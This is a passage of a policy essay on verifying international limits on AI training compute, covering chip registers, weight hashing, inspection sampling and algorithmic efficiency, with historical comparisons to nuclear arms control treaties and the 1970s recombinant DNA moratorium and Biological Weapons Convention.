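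A limit on space weapons became harder to verify during the 1970s. In the 1960s, American intelligence could easily tell a scientific satellite from a weapon. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and both armed forces and shipping companies relied on satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons. American officials concluded that a ban would require inspections that would expose too much sensitive information.

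Vaynman and Volpe put military AI in the same zone, but a limit on the size of training runs avoids part of the difficulty because it applies equally to a medical model and a weapon. Inspectors would need to know only how much computation went into a model, not what it was for. Large amounts of computation also require thousands of specialised chips. But a data centre may hold a company's most valuable models, its customers' private records and work for an intelligence agency. States accept inspections of nuclear plants partly because inspectors learn little there about the rest of their armed forces. Inspectors could learn much more from a data centre, so a limit on computing depends on how much they can verify with very little access.

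### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' work into checking that declared uses of chips are what their owners claim, and checking that there are no undeclared uses, at known data centres or hidden ones. A state that wanted to cheat would choose the violation inspectors were least likely to notice, so strong checks at known sites are of little use if hidden sites are easy to keep secret.

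Inspectors would start counting chips at the factories of TSMC and the three companies that make fast memory for AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think inspectors could follow every new AI chip from there to a registered data centre. They don't think anyone could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. They consider only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial objections. A rival could learn from the register how much computing power a country has and where it is, and use it as a list of targets in wartime. Inspectors could begin with the records companies already keep, but the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China shows those records have gaps.

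*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that officials also ask owners, at short notice, to send back particular chips. An owner who had secretly resold the chips could not return them. Export officials don't yet use this method, but trying it on exports would show whether it could work for a treaty.

Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI located the data centres housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI was looking only for large, visible sites, so governments could find more. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million have Chinese owners, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

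Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this method is reliable above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may fail below that. The New Carlisle site is a hundred times larger. A site with 1,000 chips would draw only about one megawatt, as much as many ordinary buildings. Electricity records could help narrow the search, but they would also show how much power a country's factories and military bases use. Satellites reveal few such secrets, and governments can already use them without the other side's consent.

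### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors who visit a data centre can confirm that the registered chips are present and unaltered. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says such visits are possible now but take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most thorough audits, with short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample chips, are not yet feasible. Visits are also the most intrusive method, because inspectors see a site's layout and security. Video inspection exposes less once the cameras are in place.

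A visit reveals little about what the chips did last month. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to find out, and much of the later work builds on it. It relies on a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and has three steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the weights in its memory and records a hash, a short code calculated from the copy. The hash does not reveal the weights, but any change to them would produce a different hash.
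2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for tampering and read the hashes. The developer has to produce a training record that leads to the same weights, and inspectors check the record by repeating parts of the run.

A developer could not easily invent a harmless training run that would produce a given set of weights. A genuine training record would show how much computation and what data the run used. The record would be difficult to check without showing the developer's data and methods to a foreign government, and Shavit offers a design for doing so, but not a finished system. He also could not find a simple way to distinguish a chip training a model from one forecasting the weather, so some chips would have to remain exempt until someone found one.

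Inspectors would need to examine only a sample. If a forbidden run used 1% of a company's chips, checking 230 chips at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one that was used in the run. This holds whether the company owns 100,000 chips or 10 million. If the run used 0.1% of the chips, inspectors would have to check about 2,300 for the same chance.

Shavit estimated how many inspectors the world would need, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of catching a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. By the same formula, enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 2,300 people.

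Devices could do some of this monitoring continuously. Security features inside the chips could record their use most completely, but each government would have to trust chips that its rival may have designed or handled. Separate devices avoid some of that distrust because both sides can examine them, and owners can also add them to chips they already have. Power meters, for example, could show whether a site is using more electricity than its declared work requires.

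*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another kind of device, which would sit on a data centre's network links and record a hash and a time for all traffic entering or leaving the site. If an inspector later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared work would have produced that traffic. The inspector could therefore check for undeclared work without a readable copy of the traffic. The design is only an outline so far, and it cannot help with undeclared data centres.

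*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining monitoring devices with a data centre that both sides have inspected, which would test secret models and data and release only the results. In April 2026 Harack argued in *AI Verification* that such tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. But in July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute. They expected that developing this ability would take up to five years of serious effort, which would mean about 2030 even if governments had started immediately. Baker and colleagues likewise warn that states could probably evade monitoring devices, whether built-in or separate, until researchers make substantial progress.

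If inspectors cannot tell what some chips are doing, the operator can switch them off, and inspectors can much more easily confirm that they stay off. Governments could therefore verify a complete shutdown sooner than a pacing rule or a cap, either of which would let most chips keep working. However, a complete shutdown would also stop all the work that those limits would permit.

Whistleblowing requires no new technology. An engineer could report a forbidden training run, a hidden site or a false record, and a confidential channel limited to treaty violations would reveal little else. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, and suggest interviewing staff as a supplement. However, nobody knows how well these programmes would work. A large project is likely to include someone with doubts, but a small group chosen for its loyalty may not. An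 employee who reports a government's own secret project also faces much more danger than one who reports a company, and would need protection from the state itself.

### How better algorithms weaken a limit

Better algorithms could quickly weaken a limit on FLOP. Suppose, for example, that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed. In a day it performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹, so a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, or 29 days on 1,000 chips. The table shows what the same capability would require in later years if algorithms improved 3-fold or 16-fold a year.

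| Years later | FLOP at 3-fold a year | Chips for a 29-day run | FLOP at 16-fold a year | Chips for a 29-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 333 | 6.3 × 10²² | 63 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 111 | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 4 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 37 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 1 |

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered. After a little under four years at the slower rate, or 18 months at the faster one, a cluster that small could do the run in 29 days. Negotiators could lower the limits every year, but inspectors would then have many more sites to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail before the other checks, since smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and leave fewer records. Scher and colleagues add that home computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. They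 doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

Estimates of the yearly gain differ so widely mainly because researchers measure different things. The 3-fold figure, from work by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is a long-run average based on how well language models predict text. Researchers can instead measure how much less training computation a later model needed to match an earlier model's score on a reasoning or programming test. This tends to give a higher rate because it includes improvements made after pretraining, which measures of text prediction miss. A developer may also have distilled the later model from a larger one, whose training computation is not counted in the smaller model's total.

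The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of models and years, because some progress comes in sudden jumps and many companies don't publish how much computation they use. Some methods help large training runs more than small ones, so a rate measured on the largest models may exaggerate what a small site could gain.

A treaty would itself change the rate. If nobody trained larger models, developers would eventually run out of better models for training smaller ones, and a ban on research would slow the search for new methods. The highest estimates may therefore be too high under a long halt. But a state could still use existing models to train smaller ones, so gains could exceed 3-fold in the first years.

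### What a limit on training misses

A limit on training computation does not cover the computation used to run the finished model, so it misses any capability a model gains by reasoning for longer. Governments could limit capability directly, but inspectors would then need to confirm that the model a company tested is the one it uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this confirmation as a separate task from finding chips and ruling out large training runs.

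Developers may also come to depend less on large sites. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will soon be able to spread a training run across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, and they designed their proposals to work even if it proves correct.

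Old chips limit how small a violation inspectors can detect. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his method needs. These chips make up a smaller share of the world's computing power as newer ones arrive, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share.

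A better algorithm is even harder to detect, because it can be just a few pages of code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concedes that checks on registered chips cannot rule out secret research at a small, undeclared site, or the use of its results there. The checks could still keep a forbidden method out of the largest data centres, where it would have the most effect. Scher and colleagues also worry about entirely different approaches to AI that might need far fewer chips. A treaty based on counting chips would offer little protection against those approaches.

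### Detection in time to respond

An agreement can work even if inspectors sometimes miss a violation. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state complies if the benefits it would lose by cheating outweigh what it could expect to gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each month of secret work costs 2 and has a 10% chance of producing a breakthrough worth 100. A month of cheating has an expected gain of 8. The agreement is worth 20 to the state, which loses the agreement if inspectors catch the work or if the state succeeds and reveals what it has done. A 40% chance of losing the 20 cancels the gain. Success already accounts for 10 percentage points of that, so inspectors need only a one-in-three chance of catching the work in the 90% of cases where there is no breakthrough that month.

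The more valuable the breakthrough, the more an agreement depends on how quickly inspectors can detect cheating. If the breakthrough is worth 300, the expected gain from a month of cheating rises to 28. Even inspectors who always discover the work at the end of the month cannot deter it, because the state may have succeeded by then. Weekly checks can deter it with only a one-in-three chance of detection each week, because a single week of cheating has only about a 2.5% chance of success and an expected gain of about 7.

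The example, like Coe and Vaynman's model, assumes that inspectors never make a false accusation. Real inspectors would sometimes find an unexplained power reading or a missing record, and a government that treated every one as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. A system that catches violations early will probably produce more of these false alarms, so the parties would need a quick way to investigate them.

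The time governments would have to detect cheating depends on the size of the site. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft treaty's limit, would take 100,000 chips about 29 days. A site that large would need continuous monitoring, because annual inspections would be far too slow. The same run on 1,000 hidden chips would take nearly eight years, giving informants and intelligence agencies many chances to find them. But if algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, after two years those chips could match the run in less than 11 months. If they became 16 times as efficient each year, it would take 11 days. Slow methods such as whistleblowing can therefore protect a treaty against hidden sites only as long as algorithms improve slowly.

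## What nuclear arms control achieved and why

In the first year of the atomic age, governments faced the problem of detecting cheating in time to respond. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on a new United Nations commission, warned that a government that seized an atomic plant on its own territory might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. In the same speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that an international authority own and run such plants. The plan had failed by the end of the year. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first important limit, in 1963, the world had more than 30,000 nuclear warheads.

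### The plan for international ownership

Baruch's plan grew out of a report that a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal sent to the State Department in March 1946. The report's main ideas came from consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. They thought inspection alone would fail, because inspectors would have to work out whether a lawful national plant was secretly serving a weapons programme. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant. Anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever their stated purpose.

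*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes another safeguard, which was to spread the Authority's plants among countries so that no great power would start far ahead if the system collapsed. The consultants admitted that some risk of secret work would remain. They asked whether that risk was so large that it would be better to let every nation arm itself (*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Atomic Archive). They also hoped to supply power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but this proved technically impossible.

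Baruch, a financier, made the plan tougher. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would not be able to veto. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto, since the United States could usually count on a majority at the UN. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably mattered little, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, which governments could make without a vote. The same would apply to the American and Chinese vetoes in Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty, since members could still act individually.

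The two sides also disagreed about who should go first. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would keep making bombs until the control system was working. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that the United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to go ahead. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that disarmament come first. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and each would punish violators under its own laws.

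An AI agreement could run into the same dispute. The United States would learn more about China from a register of chips than China would learn about the United States, because outsiders already know much more about American data centres than about Chinese ones.

In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect.

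Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents showing that Stalin approved a proposal for international inspection bodies in November 1946, after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. But in August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the American government was also negotiating mainly for propaganda.

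Many American officials saw little need for a deal because they expected their nuclear monopoly to last many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. Two of the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after the first American test.

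### The test ban and the bargain of 1968

Later negotiators asked for less. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that enemies can cooperate on weapons without trusting each other or settling their quarrel, because both want to avoid an unintended war, limit the damage if war comes, and spend less on preparing for it. They counted informal restraint as arms control, along with treaties, and did not assume that fewer weapons were always safer. For example, a country whose missiles could survive an attack would have less reason to fire first in a crisis.

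The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the American and Soviet governments more aware of the danger of an unintended war. The next summer they set up a direct communications link and, with Britain, signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Public anger about radioactive fallout had also pushed them towards a ban. The negotiators had hoped to include underground tests, but these can look like earthquakes on a distant seismometer. The United States wanted seven inspections a year to investigate suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty therefore left out underground tests and banned only those that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

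The treaty is still in force and greatly reduced fallout, but it did not slow the arms race much. Both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before, though the later tests were all underground. France and China refused to sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 tried to prevent this. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The others gave up the right to build any in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that these countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. A first bomb takes roughly 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium,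 so inspectors have a physical quantity to measure.

About 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The treaty is only part of the reason there are so few. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less need for a bomb, and enriching uranium is hard and expensive. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three built weapons. South Africa built six, dismantled them, and then joined in 1991.

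Earlier sharing of civilian nuclear technology had fewer safeguards and helped some countries towards a bomb. Atoms for Peace, an American programme launched in 1953, shared such technology with other countries. Dodge and Hochberg call it a discouraging precedent for AI because its materials and experts sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Rewarding members of an AI treaty with access to advanced models, as some supporters want, would carry a similar risk.

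### Where inspections failed

The 1946 report rejected inspection as the main method of control, but the IAEA relies on it today, according to a history from Y-12, the American weapons plant at Oak Ridge. Iraq showed why Oppenheimer's group had worried. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha research centre, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in other buildings there that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. The inspectors discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq had lost the war. In 1997 the IAEA introduced a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them collect dust samples, which can reveal secret work. Most countries have since accepted it.

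In North Korea, inspectors found evidence of cheating, but governments failed to stop the country from building nuclear weapons. In 1992 the IAEA's samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused to let inspectors examine two waste sites and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production but collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. No government was willing to risk a war to stop it. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm research institute, estimates that North Korea now has about 60 warheads.

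### From counting launchers to destroying missiles

By the early 1970s the superpowers had roughly equal forces, and each had satellites that could count the other's missile silos and submarines. In 1972 they signed two agreements. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers on each side for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, because each side would otherwise have built more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide what the satellites were used to monitor.

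SALT I limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The American Minuteman III carried three warheads that could hit separate targets. The United States put 550 of these missiles in its existing silos, which gave it 1,650 warheads on 550 launchers. The Soviet Union soon did the same. Better algorithms weaken a limit on chips or FLOP in a similar way.

The ABM Treaty came closer to stopping a race early, as neither side had yet built a large defensive system. It lasted 30 years, partly because missile defence was expensive and might not have worked, so neither side gave up much. The Soviet Union violated it by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty forbade one. American intelligence found the radar in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. The case supports Dodge and Hochberg's complaint about the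 Soviet record of compliance, but it also shows that a government can catch a violation and get a rival to reverse it without abandoning the treaty.

The INF Treaty of 1987 was the first to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles, ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. Inspectors watched missiles being destroyed, made visits at short notice and lived beside one missile factory in each country to check what left the gates.

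START I, signed in 1991, extended these methods to long-range weapons. Under its successor, New START, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. The inspectors learned how many warheads the missile carried and very little else. Designers of AI verification hope to use hashes and sealed monitoring devices to limit what inspectors learn in the same way.

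| Agreement | What it limited | Main methods of checking | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests above ground, in space and under water | Air samples and distant sensors | Still in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of weapons to more countries | IAEA inspections | Still in force, but North Korea left in 2003 |
| SALT I, 1972 | Long-range missile launchers | Satellites | Its term ended in 1977 |
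| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | Satellites | The United States left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles of medium range | Satellites, and inspections until 2001 | The United States left in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads a side, by its counting rules | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections | Its term ended in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads a side | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections | Its term ended in February 2026 |

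Most of these agreements capped or redirected the race when tens of thousands of weapons already existed. The world total kept rising for 23 years after the test ban and peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. In January 2026 it was 12,187, according to SIPRI, including 5,420 in Russia, 5,042 in the United States and 620 in China.

Treaties explain only part of that fall of more than 80%. The Cold War also ended, and the Soviet Union ran out of money and then broke up. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. They signed no treaty on these weapons and arranged no inspections. This was the informal cooperation that Schelling and Halperin had described, but it came after the two governments had stopped preparing to fight each other.

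### How the limits on Russia and the United States ended

A country could leave most of these treaties by giving a few months' notice. President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 because he wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. Russia responded the next day by abandoning START II, a treaty signed with the United States in 1993 that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never taken effect. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a reply to American missile defences.

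The INF Treaty ended over a violation that the two sides could not resolve. The United States accused Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile, and Russia denied it. The treaty's inspections had stopped in 2001, so inspectors could not visit the missile's factory or bases. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed, was free to build the kinds of missile the treaty banned.

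New START weakened in stages. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024, a question inspections could have helped settle. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. Trump told a reporter the idea sounded good, but the treaty ended on 5 February 2026 without an official American reply.

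For the first time since the early 1970s, no treaty limits the two largest arsenals. In The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, says the treaty's "whole value" was predictability. Each side now has to plan for what the other might do. SIPRI estimates that about 1,930 American and 2,604 Russian warheads are in storage. Each country could load some of them onto existing missiles faster than it could build new ones. The world's usable stock had already risen by about 130 warheads in the year to January 2026, though the total fell because countries were dismantling retired warheads.

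American officials want the next treaty to include China, but Kommersant's *Три в уме* reports that China is not interested because its arsenal is so much smaller. Russia wants any wider agreement to account for British and French weapons, and Britain and France refuse for the same reason as China. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping first discussed nuclear weapons as a group in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but no negotiations on limits are under way. The association, which campaigns for such limits, suggests that the five original nuclear powers begin by freezing the size of their forces.

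### Whether AI meets the same conditions

Scholars attribute nuclear restraint to shared fear, rough parity, weapons that rivals could count, scarce materials and a small number of parties. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that the failure of 1946 is a single case, and that one event, such as Stalin's death, might have changed the outcome. The later treaties aren't independent cases, because nearly all the important ones involved the same two governments.

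A shared fear of AI is harder to establish. By 1946 everyone had seen what atomic bombs did to two cities, whereas the worst predictions about AI rest on theory and on small incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. The nuclear record only partly supports pessimists who doubt that governments will accept burdensome limits before a catastrophe. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not produce an agreement, while the Cuban missile crisis, in which no nuclear weapon exploded, helped produce one within a year. A frightening near miss with AI might do the same if leaders in both countries interpreted it the same way.

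In AI, the United States and China are closer to the rough parity the superpowers had in 1972 than to the American monopoly of 1946. Chinese models trail American ones by months. But American companies have far more computing power, so an equal cap on chips would mostly restrict them, and a freeze would preserve their lead. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers, while the United States kept its advantages in bombers and multiple warheads. Negotiators could trade unequal limits in AI too, though they would find it harder to agree on what each advantage is worth.

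Zaidi and Dafoe identify a deeper difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little to its security, so it loses little by accepting a limit. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. A company or government may therefore always see a loss in agreeing not to build the next model, unless it thinks the model would be uncontrollable.

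Optimists have a stronger case when they argue that AI hardware could be counted as nuclear arms were. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, cites SALT as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate when their survival is at stake. Advanced AI chips, like enriched uranium, come from very few factories, and satellites can see the largest data centres much as they once saw missile silos. Pessimists such as Dodge and Hochberg reply that counting suits weapons better than a general-purpose technology. Vaynman and Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues' volume that nuclear technology was easier to limit because it had visible facilities and a narrow range of uses.

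AI's commercial value makes it harder to limit by treaty than nuclear weapons. When diplomats debated the Baruch Plan, nuclear power was only a hope, and governments owned nearly all the important nuclear materials and facilities. AI already earns large revenues for private companies, which would lobby against a limit. A treaty could exempt most commercial uses, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts power stations, but inspectors would then have to check many more sites than the IAEA does.

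AI models can also be copied, so inspectors could never be sure that a developer had deleted every copy, whereas they could watch a missile being cut up and know that it was gone. Optimists can point out that a stolen model is of limited use without chips, just as knowledge of bomb design has spread widely but would-be builders still struggle to get enriched uranium or plutonium. This argument applies more to training than to use, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training its successor.

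An AI agreement would currently need fewer parties than the next nuclear treaty. A deal between the United States and China would cover nearly all the leading AI developers, while the nuclear treaty has stalled partly over whether to include three, four or five countries. If more countries catch up in AI, negotiators will face the same dispute.

The nuclear caps came after the weapons existed, which makes them a better precedent for pacing AI than for halting it. Supporters of pacing can accept a cap that late if people still control the dangerous systems, but advocates of a halt cannot, because they expect the first superintelligence to cause a disaster. The best precedent for a halt is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has kept most countries from building even one bomb. But the governments that designed it already had nuclear weapons and kept them, whereas a halt would require the United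 States and China to accept the same prohibition as everyone else.

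## What restraint in biotechnology achieved and why

Unlike the builders of nuclear weapons, biologists have several times stopped before a dangerous experiment. In some cases scientists agreed among themselves to stop, and in others funders withheld money or governments signed a treaty, with very different results. Bill Joy cited the renunciation of biological weapons when he called for giving up other technologies.

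### The moratorium of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object. He feared that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain he and his staff were safe, so he postponed the experiment, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had used recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources, to give *E. coli* a working gene for antibiotic resistance. Worried scientists appealed to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg for advice.

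In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Boyer, Cohen and James Watson were among the eleven who signed the letter. The signatories admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

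Nobody had the power to enforce the request or inspect laboratories, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995). It lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed to resume work, with safeguards that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) lists the experiments that scientists should still defer, such as copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins.

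Researchers could also genetically weaken their bacteria so that they would not survive outside the laboratory. Berg and his colleagues expected this to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the participants' recommendations into detailed guidelines. Some experiments required a strain so weak that only one bacterium in 100 million would be expected to survive outside. The most dangerous experiments also required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out.

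NIH substantially relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978, as experience suggested that the dangers were small. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools taught some of them. Berg and Singer report that millions of experiments had been done with no documented hazard to public health.

### Why it held, and what it left out

The field was small, and several of its leaders had signed the letter. Scientists earned their reputations by publishing, so anyone who did a forbidden experiment would have had to hide it or admit it. NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its funding. According to the Asilomar statement, the technique had no practical application yet, so nobody lost a market by complying. The request was also temporary and left most of molecular biology unrestricted.

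Some of these conditions soon changed. In 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech to sell products made with recombinant DNA. A year later a University of California team, competing to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA before NIH had certified it. In 1978 a Harvard team took its insulin work to Porton Down, a British military research site, because it needed a laboratory with the strictest containment. Scientists would probably have found it much harder to agree on a moratorium in 1978 than in 1974.

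Berg and Singer think their caution won over the public, kept Congress from passing restrictive laws and produced rules that loosened as the evidence improved. But Fredrickson (1991), who issued the guidelines as director of NIH, recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* about five years of angry hearings, draft bills and attempts to stop the research in court. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months.

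Some scientists thought the moratorium needless from the start, and Watson later regretted signing the letter. Other critics thought Asilomar too narrow, because scientists were deciding which risks the public would bear, and because the organisers left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. Berg and Singer reply that they left out ethical and legal questions on purpose, since time was short and the applications were remote. That is a fair defence for omitting human genetic engineering, which was decades away, but a poor one for omitting weapons, because the Soviet government had already started using the new genetics to make them.

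### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers considered the weapons slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Poorer countries might also have learned from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused government may have a veto.

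The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its own weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation whose scientists tried to make bacteria that resisted antibiotics, work similar to what Berg's letter had asked scientists to defer. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible for years. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

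People who doubt arms control see this as proof that a promise without inspections restrains only those who intend to keep it, and Dodge and Hochberg expect China to treat an AI treaty the same way. Another reading relies on the account of Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992. He wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed that the American programme had continued in secret. If they were sincere, the Soviet programme was partly the result of a security dilemma, and inspections might have reassured them. But Alibek had reason to excuse his own work, and Soviet governments of the time generally resisted foreign inspectors.

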